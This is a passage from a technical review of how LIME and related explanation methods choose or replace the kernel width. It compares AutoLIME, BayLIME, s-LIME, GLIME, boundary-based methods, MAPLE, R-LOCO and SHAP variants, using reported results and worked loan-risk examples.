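Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on an unbalanced disc, a motor-driven wheel with an off-centre weight. They trained a small neural network to predict the disc's angle and speed a moment later from its current angle, speed and motor voltage. They then explained the network at two angles, using 1,000 samples for each, and compared AutoLIME with weighting all samples equally and with using one fixed kernel.

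| | Nearly straight region (angle π) | Strongly curved region (angle π/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled angles (standard deviation, radians) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| AutoLIME's setting κ, where a larger number means a narrower kernel | 0.256 | 3.377 |
| Equivalent library width, in units of the sampling spread | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of the effective neighbourhood, in radians | 0.41 | 0.36 |

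The last two rows are calculated from the kernel formula. Porcari and colleagues present the two settings as evidence that AutoLIME chooses a wide kernel for a straight region and a narrow one for a curved region. But the two neighbourhoods are almost the same size in radians. Much of the difference between the settings only offsets the wider sampling in the second case.

The curved region also can't show whether AutoLIME estimates effects correctly. The disc's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, which peaks at π/2. If the network learned this accurately, the average slope is zero in any neighbourhood centred there, so every width gives the same coefficient for angle. Narrowing the kernel mainly improves the surrogate's predicted value at the instance. Porcari and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't compare AutoLIME with OptiLIME on the same problem.

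### A width that matches the distance measure

*The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023) addresses a more specific problem. An analyst who changes LIME's distance measure but keeps its default width can accidentally make the kernel far too narrow.

With the library's default bins, each row is a list of zeros and ones. The largest possible Euclidean distance between two rows with $n$ features is $\sqrt{n}$, so the default width of $0.75\sqrt{n}$ is 75% of the maximum. They apply the same percentage to other distances. For the family of distances $L_k$, which includes Manhattan distance at $k = 1$ and Euclidean distance at $k = 2$, the width becomes

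$$w = 0.75\, n^{1/k}.$$

Nothing is optimised here, and the rule needs no data beyond the number of features.

They tested it with random forests on synthetic datasets of 10 to 40 features, and then on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. On the breast-cancer data, the CSI was 99.39 with Euclidean distance and the default width. It dropped to 9.48 when they switched to Manhattan distance without changing the width, and rose to 99.35 with the new width.

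The feature rankings followed the same pattern. With the old width, a feature's position under Manhattan distance differed from its position under Euclidean distance by an average of 8.7 places. Two unrelated rankings of 30 features would differ by about 10 places. With the new width, the average difference was 0.2.

The failure probably occurred because the kernel gave almost no weight to nearly all the data. With quartile bins, a typical row differs from the instance in 22 or 23 of the 30 features. Under Manhattan distance and the old width, the library's kernel would give such a row a weight of about 0.0000003. The new width raises this to 0.61, close to the 0.51 it gets by default.

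The rule therefore converts the default neighbourhood from one distance measure to another, including its lack of locality. It doesn't justify the 75%. A CSI of 99.4 doesn't justify it either, since any width gives about that value if the confidence intervals have the right length.

### BayLIME: making the width matter less

BayLIME leaves the kernel width to the user but tries to reduce its influence by mixing in prior coefficients, as described earlier. The Bayesian regression that Zhao and colleagues use gives

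$$\mu_n = (\lambda I + \alpha X^\top W X)^{-1}(\lambda \mu_0 + \alpha X^\top W y).$$

Here $X$ contains the sampled rows, $y$ the model's outputs, and $W$ the kernel weights. The user's prior coefficients are $\mu_0$, and $\lambda$ is the confidence placed in them. The number $\alpha$ is larger when the outputs lie closer to a straight line. For one standardised feature and $n$ samples that all have weight $w_c$, the formula reduces to a weighted average:

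$$\mu_n = p\,\mu_0 + (1 - p)\,\beta, \qquad p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w_c n},$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient from the samples alone and $p$ is the prior's share of the answer. LIME's own ridge penalty is a special case, with a prior that sets every coefficient to zero and counts about as much as one sample of full weight.

If the prior's share stays at 80%, a change of 1 in $\beta$ changes the explanation by only 0.2. But narrowing the kernel reduces $w_c$, which raises that share, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose the bank's analyst enters a prior coefficient of +0.20 for debt and lets it count as 20 samples of full weight. These numbers, like the others, are invented.

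| | Wide kernel | Narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of the samples | 180 | 5 |
| Coefficient from the samples alone | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Prior's share | 10% | 80% |
| BayLIME's coefficient | −0.07 | +0.10 |

In the samples, more debt lowers the predicted risk at both kernel widths. But with the narrow kernel, more debt raises the risk in BayLIME's explanation, because that result comes mostly from the analyst's prior.

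To test robustness, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths from a range they considered usable. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths and used the median ratio as their measure. They compared eight explainers, including LIME and several versions of BayLIME. Versions with an informative prior were clearly less sensitive to the width than LIME. The version that starts from zero and estimates $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from the samples did about as well as LIME, so the improvement came from the prior knowledge.

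A method that ignored the model and always returned the prior would get a perfect score on this measure. The test therefore confirms that a prior steadies the coefficients, but it can't show that the steadier coefficients are more accurate. The priors were averages of earlier LIME explanations of similar cases, and those explanations needed a kernel width too. Zhao and colleagues treat the prior as independent of the kernel, but it is independent only of the width used for the new case.

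Their tests with hidden triggers in images are better evidence on accuracy because the correct answer was known. The prior was an automatic detector's estimate of the trigger's location. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted area and the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the highlighted area | Overlap, BadNet attack | Overlap, TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
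| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The improvements over LIME are small, but they show that even an imperfect prior can help. However, these priors came from a tool that had analysed the classifier, not from anyone's opinion about what the explanation should look like.

Where the prior comes from largely determines whether BayLIME reduces confirmation bias or adds to it. A prior from a separate test of the model is a second measurement, and averaging two measurements is good practice. But if the prior is based on what loan officers believe about debt, it moves the explanation towards what people expect, whatever the model does. Zhao and colleagues call it "cheating" to choose a prior because its explanation looks good to users. They also acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that users should treat a prior as evidence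 and shouldn't discard it without good reason.

A reader can remove the effect of a prior, even one based on opinion, if the report gives the prior and its share, but cannot undo hidden tuning. In the narrow-kernel example, subtracting 80% of +0.20 from +0.10 leaves −0.06, and dividing by the remaining 20% recovers the −0.30 from the samples. With several correlated features, the reader would need the full formula. Reporting only the final +0.10 hides the expectation as effectively as discarding a kernel width without reporting it.

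Readers can't tell from the name BayLIME whether any prior knowledge was used. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes its version as using BayesianRidge from the scikit-learn library. The standard form of that regression centres its prior on zero, as did the BayLIME version that was no more robust than LIME in Zhao and colleagues' test.

### What each rule leaves to the user

Every one of these rules still depends on human choices. The table includes Kopper's proposal to use the smallest width with stable coefficients.

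| Rule | What determines the width | What a person still chooses | Can the person choose before seeing the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopper's smallest stable width | Variation between repeated runs | How much variation to accept, and the number of samples | Yes, with a numerical limit instead of a judgement from plots |
| OptiLIME | A target R² | The target, the range of widths to search and the number of features in the explanation | Yes, but lowering the target after an unstable result reopens the choice |
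| AutoLIME | The pattern of errors across all samples | The spread of the samples and the boundary in the Huber loss | Yes |
| Metric-aware width | The number of features and the distance measure | The distance measure and the 75% | Yes, without running the model |
| BayLIME | The user, as in LIME | The width, the prior coefficients and usually their weight | Yes, if the prior doesn't come from an explanation of the same case |

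The choices a rule leaves open are often easier to defend than a kernel width. Few people have a view on whether a width should be 0.3 or 0.6, but a bank could adopt a target R² of 0.9 for every applicant and publish it. An analyst who followed that policy could no longer choose an applicant's width by whether the resulting explanation looked right.

The protection disappears if the analyst can change the rule after seeing the result. OptiLIME with targets of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, AutoLIME and the library's default can together produce up to five different explanations of the same prediction. That is as many as the analyst in the earlier example could get by trying five widths, and each comes with a technical justification. The analyst therefore has to commit in advance to both the rule and its settings. He also has to decide in advance what to do if the rule fails, for instance if no width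 reaches the target, because otherwise he could go back to choosing a width by hand.

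## Can the neighbourhood be defined by something other than a radius around the instance?

An automatic rule can pick the kernel width, but it keeps LIME's idea that a case matters less the farther it lies from the instance. Other methods change that idea. Some draw all their samples close to the instance, so they need no kernel. Others search for the nearest place where the decision changes, use the data or the model to determine which cases are similar, or compare the instance with a reference group. The question for each method is whether it removes the choice of neighbourhood, moves it to another setting, or bases it on the purpose of the explanation.

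### Sampling close to the instance

*s-LIME* shows how LIME can fail when its kernel is too narrow. The paper explains one prediction of a random forest trained on wine data, with binning off, at three kernel widths. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero.

The ridge penalty shrank the slopes to these zeros because nearly all the weight was on the instance itself, and the same probably happened in Kopper's linear test. The zeros therefore don't mean that no feature mattered. With ten standardised features and 5,000 rows, the earlier formula gives the sampled rows a combined weight of about 0.0000005, compared with 1 for the instance.

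The s-LIME method replaces LIME's separate sampling and weighting steps with a single sampling step. For tabular data, it draws each row from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with standard deviation σ, and weights all rows equally. Reducing σ therefore brings the rows closer to the instance rather than leaving most of them with almost no weight. As σ approaches zero, the surrogate's coefficients for a differentiable model approach the model's gradient, so they have a clear meaning even in a very small neighbourhood.

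The table gives each method's average R² on two tabular datasets, at the σ or width where that average was highest.

| Model | Diabetes, LIME | Diabetes, s-LIME | COMPAS, LIME | COMPAS, s-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

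R² rose a lot for the smooth models and hardly at all for the tree models, as one would expect if a tree's output is flat close to the instance. But this comparison favours s-LIME, because R² measures the fit in each method's own neighbourhood, and s-LIME can shrink its neighbourhood until a smooth model is almost linear there.

A second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the neighbourhood. The features that a sparse logistic regression uses are known, so *s-LIME* could count how many of them each method ranked as important. On COMPAS, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. On Diabetes, s-LIME again found all of them and LIME found 88%. Logistic regression is an easy case, though, since its gradient points in the same direction everywhere. The two methods performed equally well on decision trees.

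Someone still has to choose σ, and the best value can vary greatly between instances. For a deep network that classified stars by their changing brightness, R² peaked at a σ of 0.0001 for one instance, 0.003 for another and 0.02 for a third.

Tan and colleagues also sample close to the instance in GLIME. Earlier, their equivalence result showed that LIME's weighted samples can be replaced by direct ones. GLIME goes further, since it lets the user pick a different distribution altogether, such as a uniform or a Laplace distribution. (A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than a normal one and more values far from the centre.)

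The shape of the distribution then becomes another choice. Take the cubic model from earlier, $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, with the instance at 0 and samples that have a standard deviation of $s$. The surrogate's slope is the average of $a^4$ divided by the average of $a^2$, minus 3:

| Distribution | Slope | Slope at $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1.8s^2 - 3$ | −1.2 |
| Normal | $3s^2 - 3$ | 0 |
| Laplace | $6s^2 - 3$ | +3 |

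Three analysts could sample from distributions with the same centre and the same spread and report a negative effect, no effect and a positive effect. The Laplace samples reach farther into the region where the curve rises. Setting GLIME's σ to 1 for both the uniform and Laplace distributions gives them different standard deviations, 0.58 and 1.41 respectively, because σ is half the range of the uniform distribution but the scale parameter of the Laplace distribution.

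Direct sampling therefore avoids wasted rows but does not determine how large the neighbourhood should be. Comparing widths also takes more computation than in LIME, which can reuse the same rows and model outputs at every width, whereas a new σ normally requires new rows and new queries to the model.

### Looking for the decision boundary

If the classifier refuses every sample near an applicant, a surrogate fitted to those decisions can't show what separates refusal from approval. Laugel and colleagues argue that the neighbourhood should be centred on the decision boundary, where the classifier's decision changes.

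They start from a failure of LIME on half-moons data, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest on this data and ran LIME with default settings on three points in different parts of the plane. For each surrogate, they drew the line where its prediction is 0.5, which is the surrogate's version of the boundary.

The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's nearest boundary ran in a different direction at each point. At one of the points, the line sloped upwards while the nearest stretch of boundary sloped downwards. All three of LIME's lines reflected the overall division between the crescents. Laugel and colleagues conclude that features with an influence across the whole dataset can hide those that matter only locally.

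Their own method has three steps:

1. Draw points in an expanding sphere around the instance until some of them get a different decision, and keep the closest of these.
2. Draw new points evenly from a ball centred on that one.
3. Record the classifier's decision for each new point, and fit the surrogate to those decisions.

They compared it with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose kernel width they had reduced and tuned for each dataset. They scored each surrogate on points drawn from a ball around the instance, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest row. The score is the AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

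| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Laugel and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width closed nearly all of the gap on half-moons but made almost no difference on the four real datasets. The number of features probably explains this, since half-moons has only two, and a narrow kernel on a table with many features gives very few rows any weight. The tuned version did slightly worse than the default on tennis, perhaps because Laugel and colleagues considered only narrower widths.

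The comparison favours their method because AUC measures how well a surrogate separates the two decisions. Their surrogate learns from decisions on both sides of the boundary, while LIME's learns to reproduce probabilities. AUC is also undefined when all the test points get the same decision, so with such a small test ball, the averages probably reflect instances close to a boundary, where their method has the greatest advantage. They acknowledge that a test radius can be too small to reach the boundary. In the method's favour, the test ball is centred on the instance and not on the boundary point used for fitting.

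They also set the radius of the fitting ball by hand, to 0.3 for every dataset. This choice matters for the bank's stepped model from earlier, which refuses applicants whose debt is below 0.3 or above 0.7 standard deviations and approves those in between. For the woman with a debt of 1, the nearest approved debt is just under 0.7, so the ball is centred there. With a radius of 0.3, the ball contains only approvals on one side and refusals on the other, and a line fitted to the decisions (1 for refusal, 0 for approval) has a slope of 2.5. With a radius of 0.6, the ball also includes some refused applicants with low debt, and the slope drops to 0.56.

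Even so, this choice is easier to interpret than LIME's kernel width, because the surrogate describes what separates her from the nearest approval. Poyiadzi and colleagues say the method clearly defines which part of the boundary is relevant, but that one boundary point may not be enough if the boundary lies near the instance in several directions. The nearest point also depends on how the analyst measures distance. It might be an applicant who differs from her mainly in age, which she can't change.

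Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, present LORE, which explores more of the decision boundary. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate cases and keeps the best. LORE searches once for cases close to the instance with the same decision, and once for close cases with a different decision. It balances the sizes of the two sets, so the surrogate's training data always includes both outcomes.

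LORE then fits a small decision tree instead of a line. The explanation consists of the rule that the tree applies to the instance and rules that would lead to a different decision. For the bank's stepped model, a tree could include the rule that debts between 0.3 and 0.7 lead to approval, which a straight line can't represent.

The neighbourhood now depends on the number of cases, the number of rounds of searching, and the probabilities of altering and recombining cases. None of these has an obvious connection with what an applicant wants to know. Because the search favours cases close to the instance, more rounds will probably produce a tighter neighbourhood, so the number of rounds may act as a kernel width. LORE also needs a distance measure. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as a weighted sum of the mismatches on categorical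 features and a normalised distance on numeric ones, much like Huang's measure. Poyiadzi and colleagues find it unclear what "local" means in LORE.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) finds points near the decision boundary using adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's decision. It first draws 150 points near the instance. An attack moves each point across the boundary, and a second attack moves the resulting point back across. This gives 150 pairs of points close to the boundary, with one point of each pair on either side, and *ABLE* fits a logistic regression to them as the surrogate.

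Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets with three kinds of neural network each. The best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. On one forest-cover model, ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because each method was tested on samples from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was tiny. ABLE adds normally distributed noise to the instance and shortens the noise to a length of 0.2 whenever it is longer. With six or more features, it nearly always is, so almost every point lies exactly 0.2 from the instance. With 23 features, that is about 0.04 standard deviations per feature. LIME's test samples were spread much more widely, and a model is usually harder to imitate over a larger region.

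Khadka and colleagues chose a radius of 0.2 because it gave the highest fidelity. This gave ABLE little extra advantage, since a radius of 1.0 lowered average fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890. It is more surprising that a surrogate trained on decisions at the boundary reproduces the model's probabilities around the instance so accurately. An independent test on a shared region would be useful.

The methods differ less in stability. After a small change to the instance, the overlap between the top five features was 0.90 to 0.93 for the four versions of ABLE, 0.90 for GLIME and 0.88 for LIME. Three of the ABLE versions need the model's gradients, which a random forest doesn't have. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, but it had the lowest fidelity of the four, at 0.831.

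### Letting the data or the model define similarity

Some methods learn from the data which cases are similar. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018) introduces MAPLE, which trains a random forest on the outputs of the model to be explained. Each tree sorts the training cases into groups called leaves. A case counts as near the instance if many trees put the two in the same leaf.

With $K$ trees, where $n_k(x)$ is the number of training cases that share the instance's leaf in tree $k$, the weight of case $x_i$ is

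$$w(x_i, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ shares the leaf of } x \text{ in tree } k]}{n_k(x)}.$$

Suppose the applicant's leaf contains 10 cases in the first of two trees and 20 in the second. A case in both leaves gets a weight of (1/10 + 1/20)/2 = 0.075, and a case in only the second gets 0.025. MAPLE then selects the features that best separate high outputs from low ones at the first split of a tree, and fits a weighted linear regression using those features.

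This deals with two of the earlier problems with distance. If the bank's model ignores age, the trees will seldom split on it, so two applicants of very different ages can still be near each other. Putting income on a logarithmic scale instead of in dollars also makes almost no difference, because a tree uses only the order of the values when it assigns training cases to leaves. The neighbourhood also consists of real cases, so it doesn't include people who are unlikely to exist.

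Leaf size replaces kernel width as the setting that controls how large the neighbourhood is. If each tree had a single leaf, every case would get the same weight and the surrogate would be a global regression. If each leaf held only two or three cases, the surrogate would have too little data for a stable fit. An analyst could choose the leaf size that makes the forest predict best, but that size needn't match the scale an applicant is asking about.

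MAPLE also tends to exclude the sharp changes in output that boundary methods are designed to find, because trees split at those changes and a leaf usually ends there. For the applicant with a debt of 1, the nearby cases would mostly have debts between 0.7 and 1.3, where her risk is constant. MAPLE would then give debt a coefficient near zero, while the method of Laugel and colleagues would give it a large positive one, and both would describe the bank's model correctly.

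DLIME groups the training cases by hierarchical clustering and uses the cases closest to the instance, so it gives the same explanation every time. Poyiadzi and colleagues review two other methods, LEAP and PALEX. LEAP runs LIME in a space with fewer dimensions, and PALEX weights cases by how often they appear together with the instance in common patterns of values. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* changes only the surrogate, replacing the linear model with a more flexible one. It keeps LIME's kernel and width, so it doesn't improve how the neighbourhood is chosen.

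Amoukou and Brunel, whose test on German credit data showed how often LIME's signs depend on the width, propose R-LOCO, which groups cases by which features matter for them. For each feature, R-LOCO trains a model without that feature and measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes. This gives every case a list of importance scores, and a clustering algorithm groups cases with similar lists. The explanation of an instance is the average importance of each feature across the cases in that instance's group.

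Two applicants can therefore be in the same group even if their debts and incomes differ greatly, as long as the same features matter for both. To test this, Amoukou and Brunel used formulas in which one or two features determine which others have an effect. They left out these switching features and checked how many of the features that affected each case were among the highest ranked.

| Method | Linear effects | Curved effects | Interacting effects |
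|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Same method, but grouping by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

In the linear test, two of the five remaining features affected each case, so guessing would have found 40% of them. LIME did only slightly better. Because the correct answers were known, this is stronger evidence than a fidelity score. But the test formula was made of separate regions, which is ideal for a method that looks for regions. A model whose effects change gradually would have no clear groups to find.

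R-LOCO's default clustering algorithm, Affinity Propagation, sets the number of clusters automatically, while K-means has to be given one. The number hardly mattered in the linear test, where K-means found between 96% and 98% of the relevant features with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. With interacting effects, it found 57% to 64%. An analyst can also check how much the importance scores vary within each group, which gives some grounds for preferring one grouping to another.

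R-LOCO still uses distance to place a new case in a group. The formula adds up the distances from the case to all members of each group and picks the group with the smallest total. As written, this favours small groups, because 10 members at a distance of 3 have a lower total than 100 members at a distance of 1. Averaging the distances would avoid the problem.

R-LOCO's scores also have no sign, so they show that debt matters for a group of applicants but not whether it raises or lowers their risk. Leaving out the sign can also affect how cases are grouped. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model in which one feature has a positive effect for half the cases and an equally strong negative effect for the other half. The importance scores are the same for both halves, so the clustering can't separate them. They suggest adding a signed score.

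On two real datasets, they masked the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much predictive accuracy fell. R-LOCO did best on one dataset, and the results on the other were mixed. R-LOCO defines importance as a loss of predictive accuracy, so this test again measures something close to what the method was designed to find.

### Comparing the instance with a reference group

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among the members of a team. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the team. If we start from the model's average output and reveal the applicant's feature values one at a time, the expected output can change at each step. The Shapley value of debt is the change when her debt is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

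KernelSHAP estimates these values with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive its weights mathematically so that users don't have to choose a kernel by rule of thumb. If there are $M$ features and a sampled row keeps $k$ of the instance's values, its weight is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

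The table compares these weights for four features with those of LIME at its default width and with its default bins.

| Values kept from the instance | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In KernelSHAP, a row that keeps one of the applicant's values counts as much as a row that keeps three, so the weight doesn't measure closeness. The formula gives infinite weight to rows that keep all or none of the values. This forces the surrogate to match the model's prediction at the instance, as the anchored surrogates of Koriche and colleagues do. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual kernel can divide credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

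The kernel width is gone, but KernelSHAP still needs values for the features that haven't been revealed. It takes them from a reference group, often a sample of the training data. In the bank's stepped model, suppose that debt is the only feature that affects the prediction. The Shapley value of debt is then the applicant's risk of 0.60 minus the average risk in the reference group:

| Reference group | Average risk | Shapley value of debt |
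|---|---|---|
| Applicants with average debt | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Approved applicants with slightly less debt | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Applicants with debts between 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.60 | 0 |

The sign depends on the reference group, just as it can depend on the kernel width in LIME, but here each result comes with a comparison people can understand. An applicant who wants to know how she differs from those who got the loan needs the second row.

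The analyst also has to decide how to fill in the missing values. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. If the missing values are drawn without regard to the known ones, the result can be unrealistic applicants. Drawing them from cases that resemble the applicant on the known features avoids this, but then a feature the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. The two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent.

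Even with independent features, a Shapley value is less local than it may appear. Amoukou and Brunel analyse a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. When the sixth feature is negative, features 3 and 4 have no effect but still get credit. If both signs are equally likely, an active feature gets three quarters of its linear effect and an inactive one gets a quarter. The inactive feature gets this share because the Shapley value averages over all orders of revealing the features, and in half of them the inactive feature is revealed before the sixth. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as an error. It is at least a poor answer to a question about this case alone, though it makes sense as part of a comparison with the whole population.

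In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) make Shapley values more local by bringing back a width. Their Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to reference cases closer to the instance. When a set of features is hidden, each reference case gets a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the instance on the hidden features and $\sigma$ is the width.

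With a very large σ, the result is the same as KernelSHAP's. As σ approaches zero, all the values shrink to zero, because the instance is compared only with cases identical to it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the values over a range of widths. This requires no extra queries, since only the weights change.

One of their sweeps explains a prediction of daily bicycle hires on a hot day. In the explanation, the temperature lowers the predicted number of hires at small kernel widths and raises it at large ones. They support this change of sign with correlations in the data. Over all days, hires rise with temperature (a correlation of 0.47), but among days about as hot as this one, the correlation is −0.08. This support is limited, partly because −0.08 is close to zero and partly because a correlation in the data needn't show what the model does. A drop in cycling in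 very hot weather is plausible, but they also offer an explanation for a less expected reversal, in which a larger share of lower-status residents raised the predicted price of a house.

They also tested how well the method predicts the model's output when some features change. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width did best for changes within a small neighbourhood. This was to be expected because the test weighted errors with a similar kernel. The advantage was smaller on datasets with more features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance in many dimensions.

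The design of another of their tests doesn't favour local methods. They built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone when it classified a row as real, and from an irrelevant column when it classified the row as artificial. KernelSHAP's artificial rows partly hid the model's reliance on race. Neighbourhood SHAP, with a width of 0.5, attributed nothing to the irrelevant column and a larger share to race. Replacing a feature with a value from a similar case is less likely to produce an unrealistic row, so the model had fewer occasions to switch to the irrelevant column.

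Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a width for a second purpose in their Smoothed SHAP, which averages the Shapley values of cases around the instance. Each feature can have its own width. In their example, a model predicts a person's fitness from features including weight and age. Bathroom scales are imprecise and weight varies during the day, so weight gets a width that reflects this variation. Age doesn't vary in this way, so its width is close to zero. An analyst can therefore set the width by measuring the variation, without looking at the explanation.

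### Matching the neighbourhood to the question

None of these methods removes the choice altogether, but they differ in what could settle it.

| Method | What takes the place of LIME's kernel width | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| s-LIME and GLIME | The spread and shape of the samples | The size of change that the reader cares about |
| Laugel and colleagues' method | The nearest change of decision, and the radius around it | The decision in question, but not the radius |
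| LORE | The search settings and the distance measure | Nothing obvious |
| ABLE | The radius of the starting points | Only a fidelity score so far |
| MAPLE | The size of the leaves | The forest's accuracy, which may not suit the question |
| R-LOCO | The importance measure and the clustering | How similar the scores are within a group |
| KernelSHAP | The reference group and the treatment of missing values | The comparison that the reader has in mind |
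| Neighbourhood SHAP | The reference group and a width | The same comparison, but not the width |
| Smoothed SHAP | A width for each feature | The uncertainty in each measurement |

For some questions, it is better to define the neighbourhood by something other than a radius. An applicant who asks what separates her from approval can use a boundary method, and one who asks how she compares with successful applicants can use KernelSHAP with those applicants as the reference group. In both cases, the question rules out most of the possible neighbourhoods before anyone has seen a coefficient.

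The question rarely settles every detail. A bank that compares refused applicants with approved ones has to decide whether to include approvals from the past month or the past five years, and whether to include people who borrowed much larger sums. These decisions can change the explanation, but a loan officer can judge whether they are reasonable without knowing which features it will rank highest.
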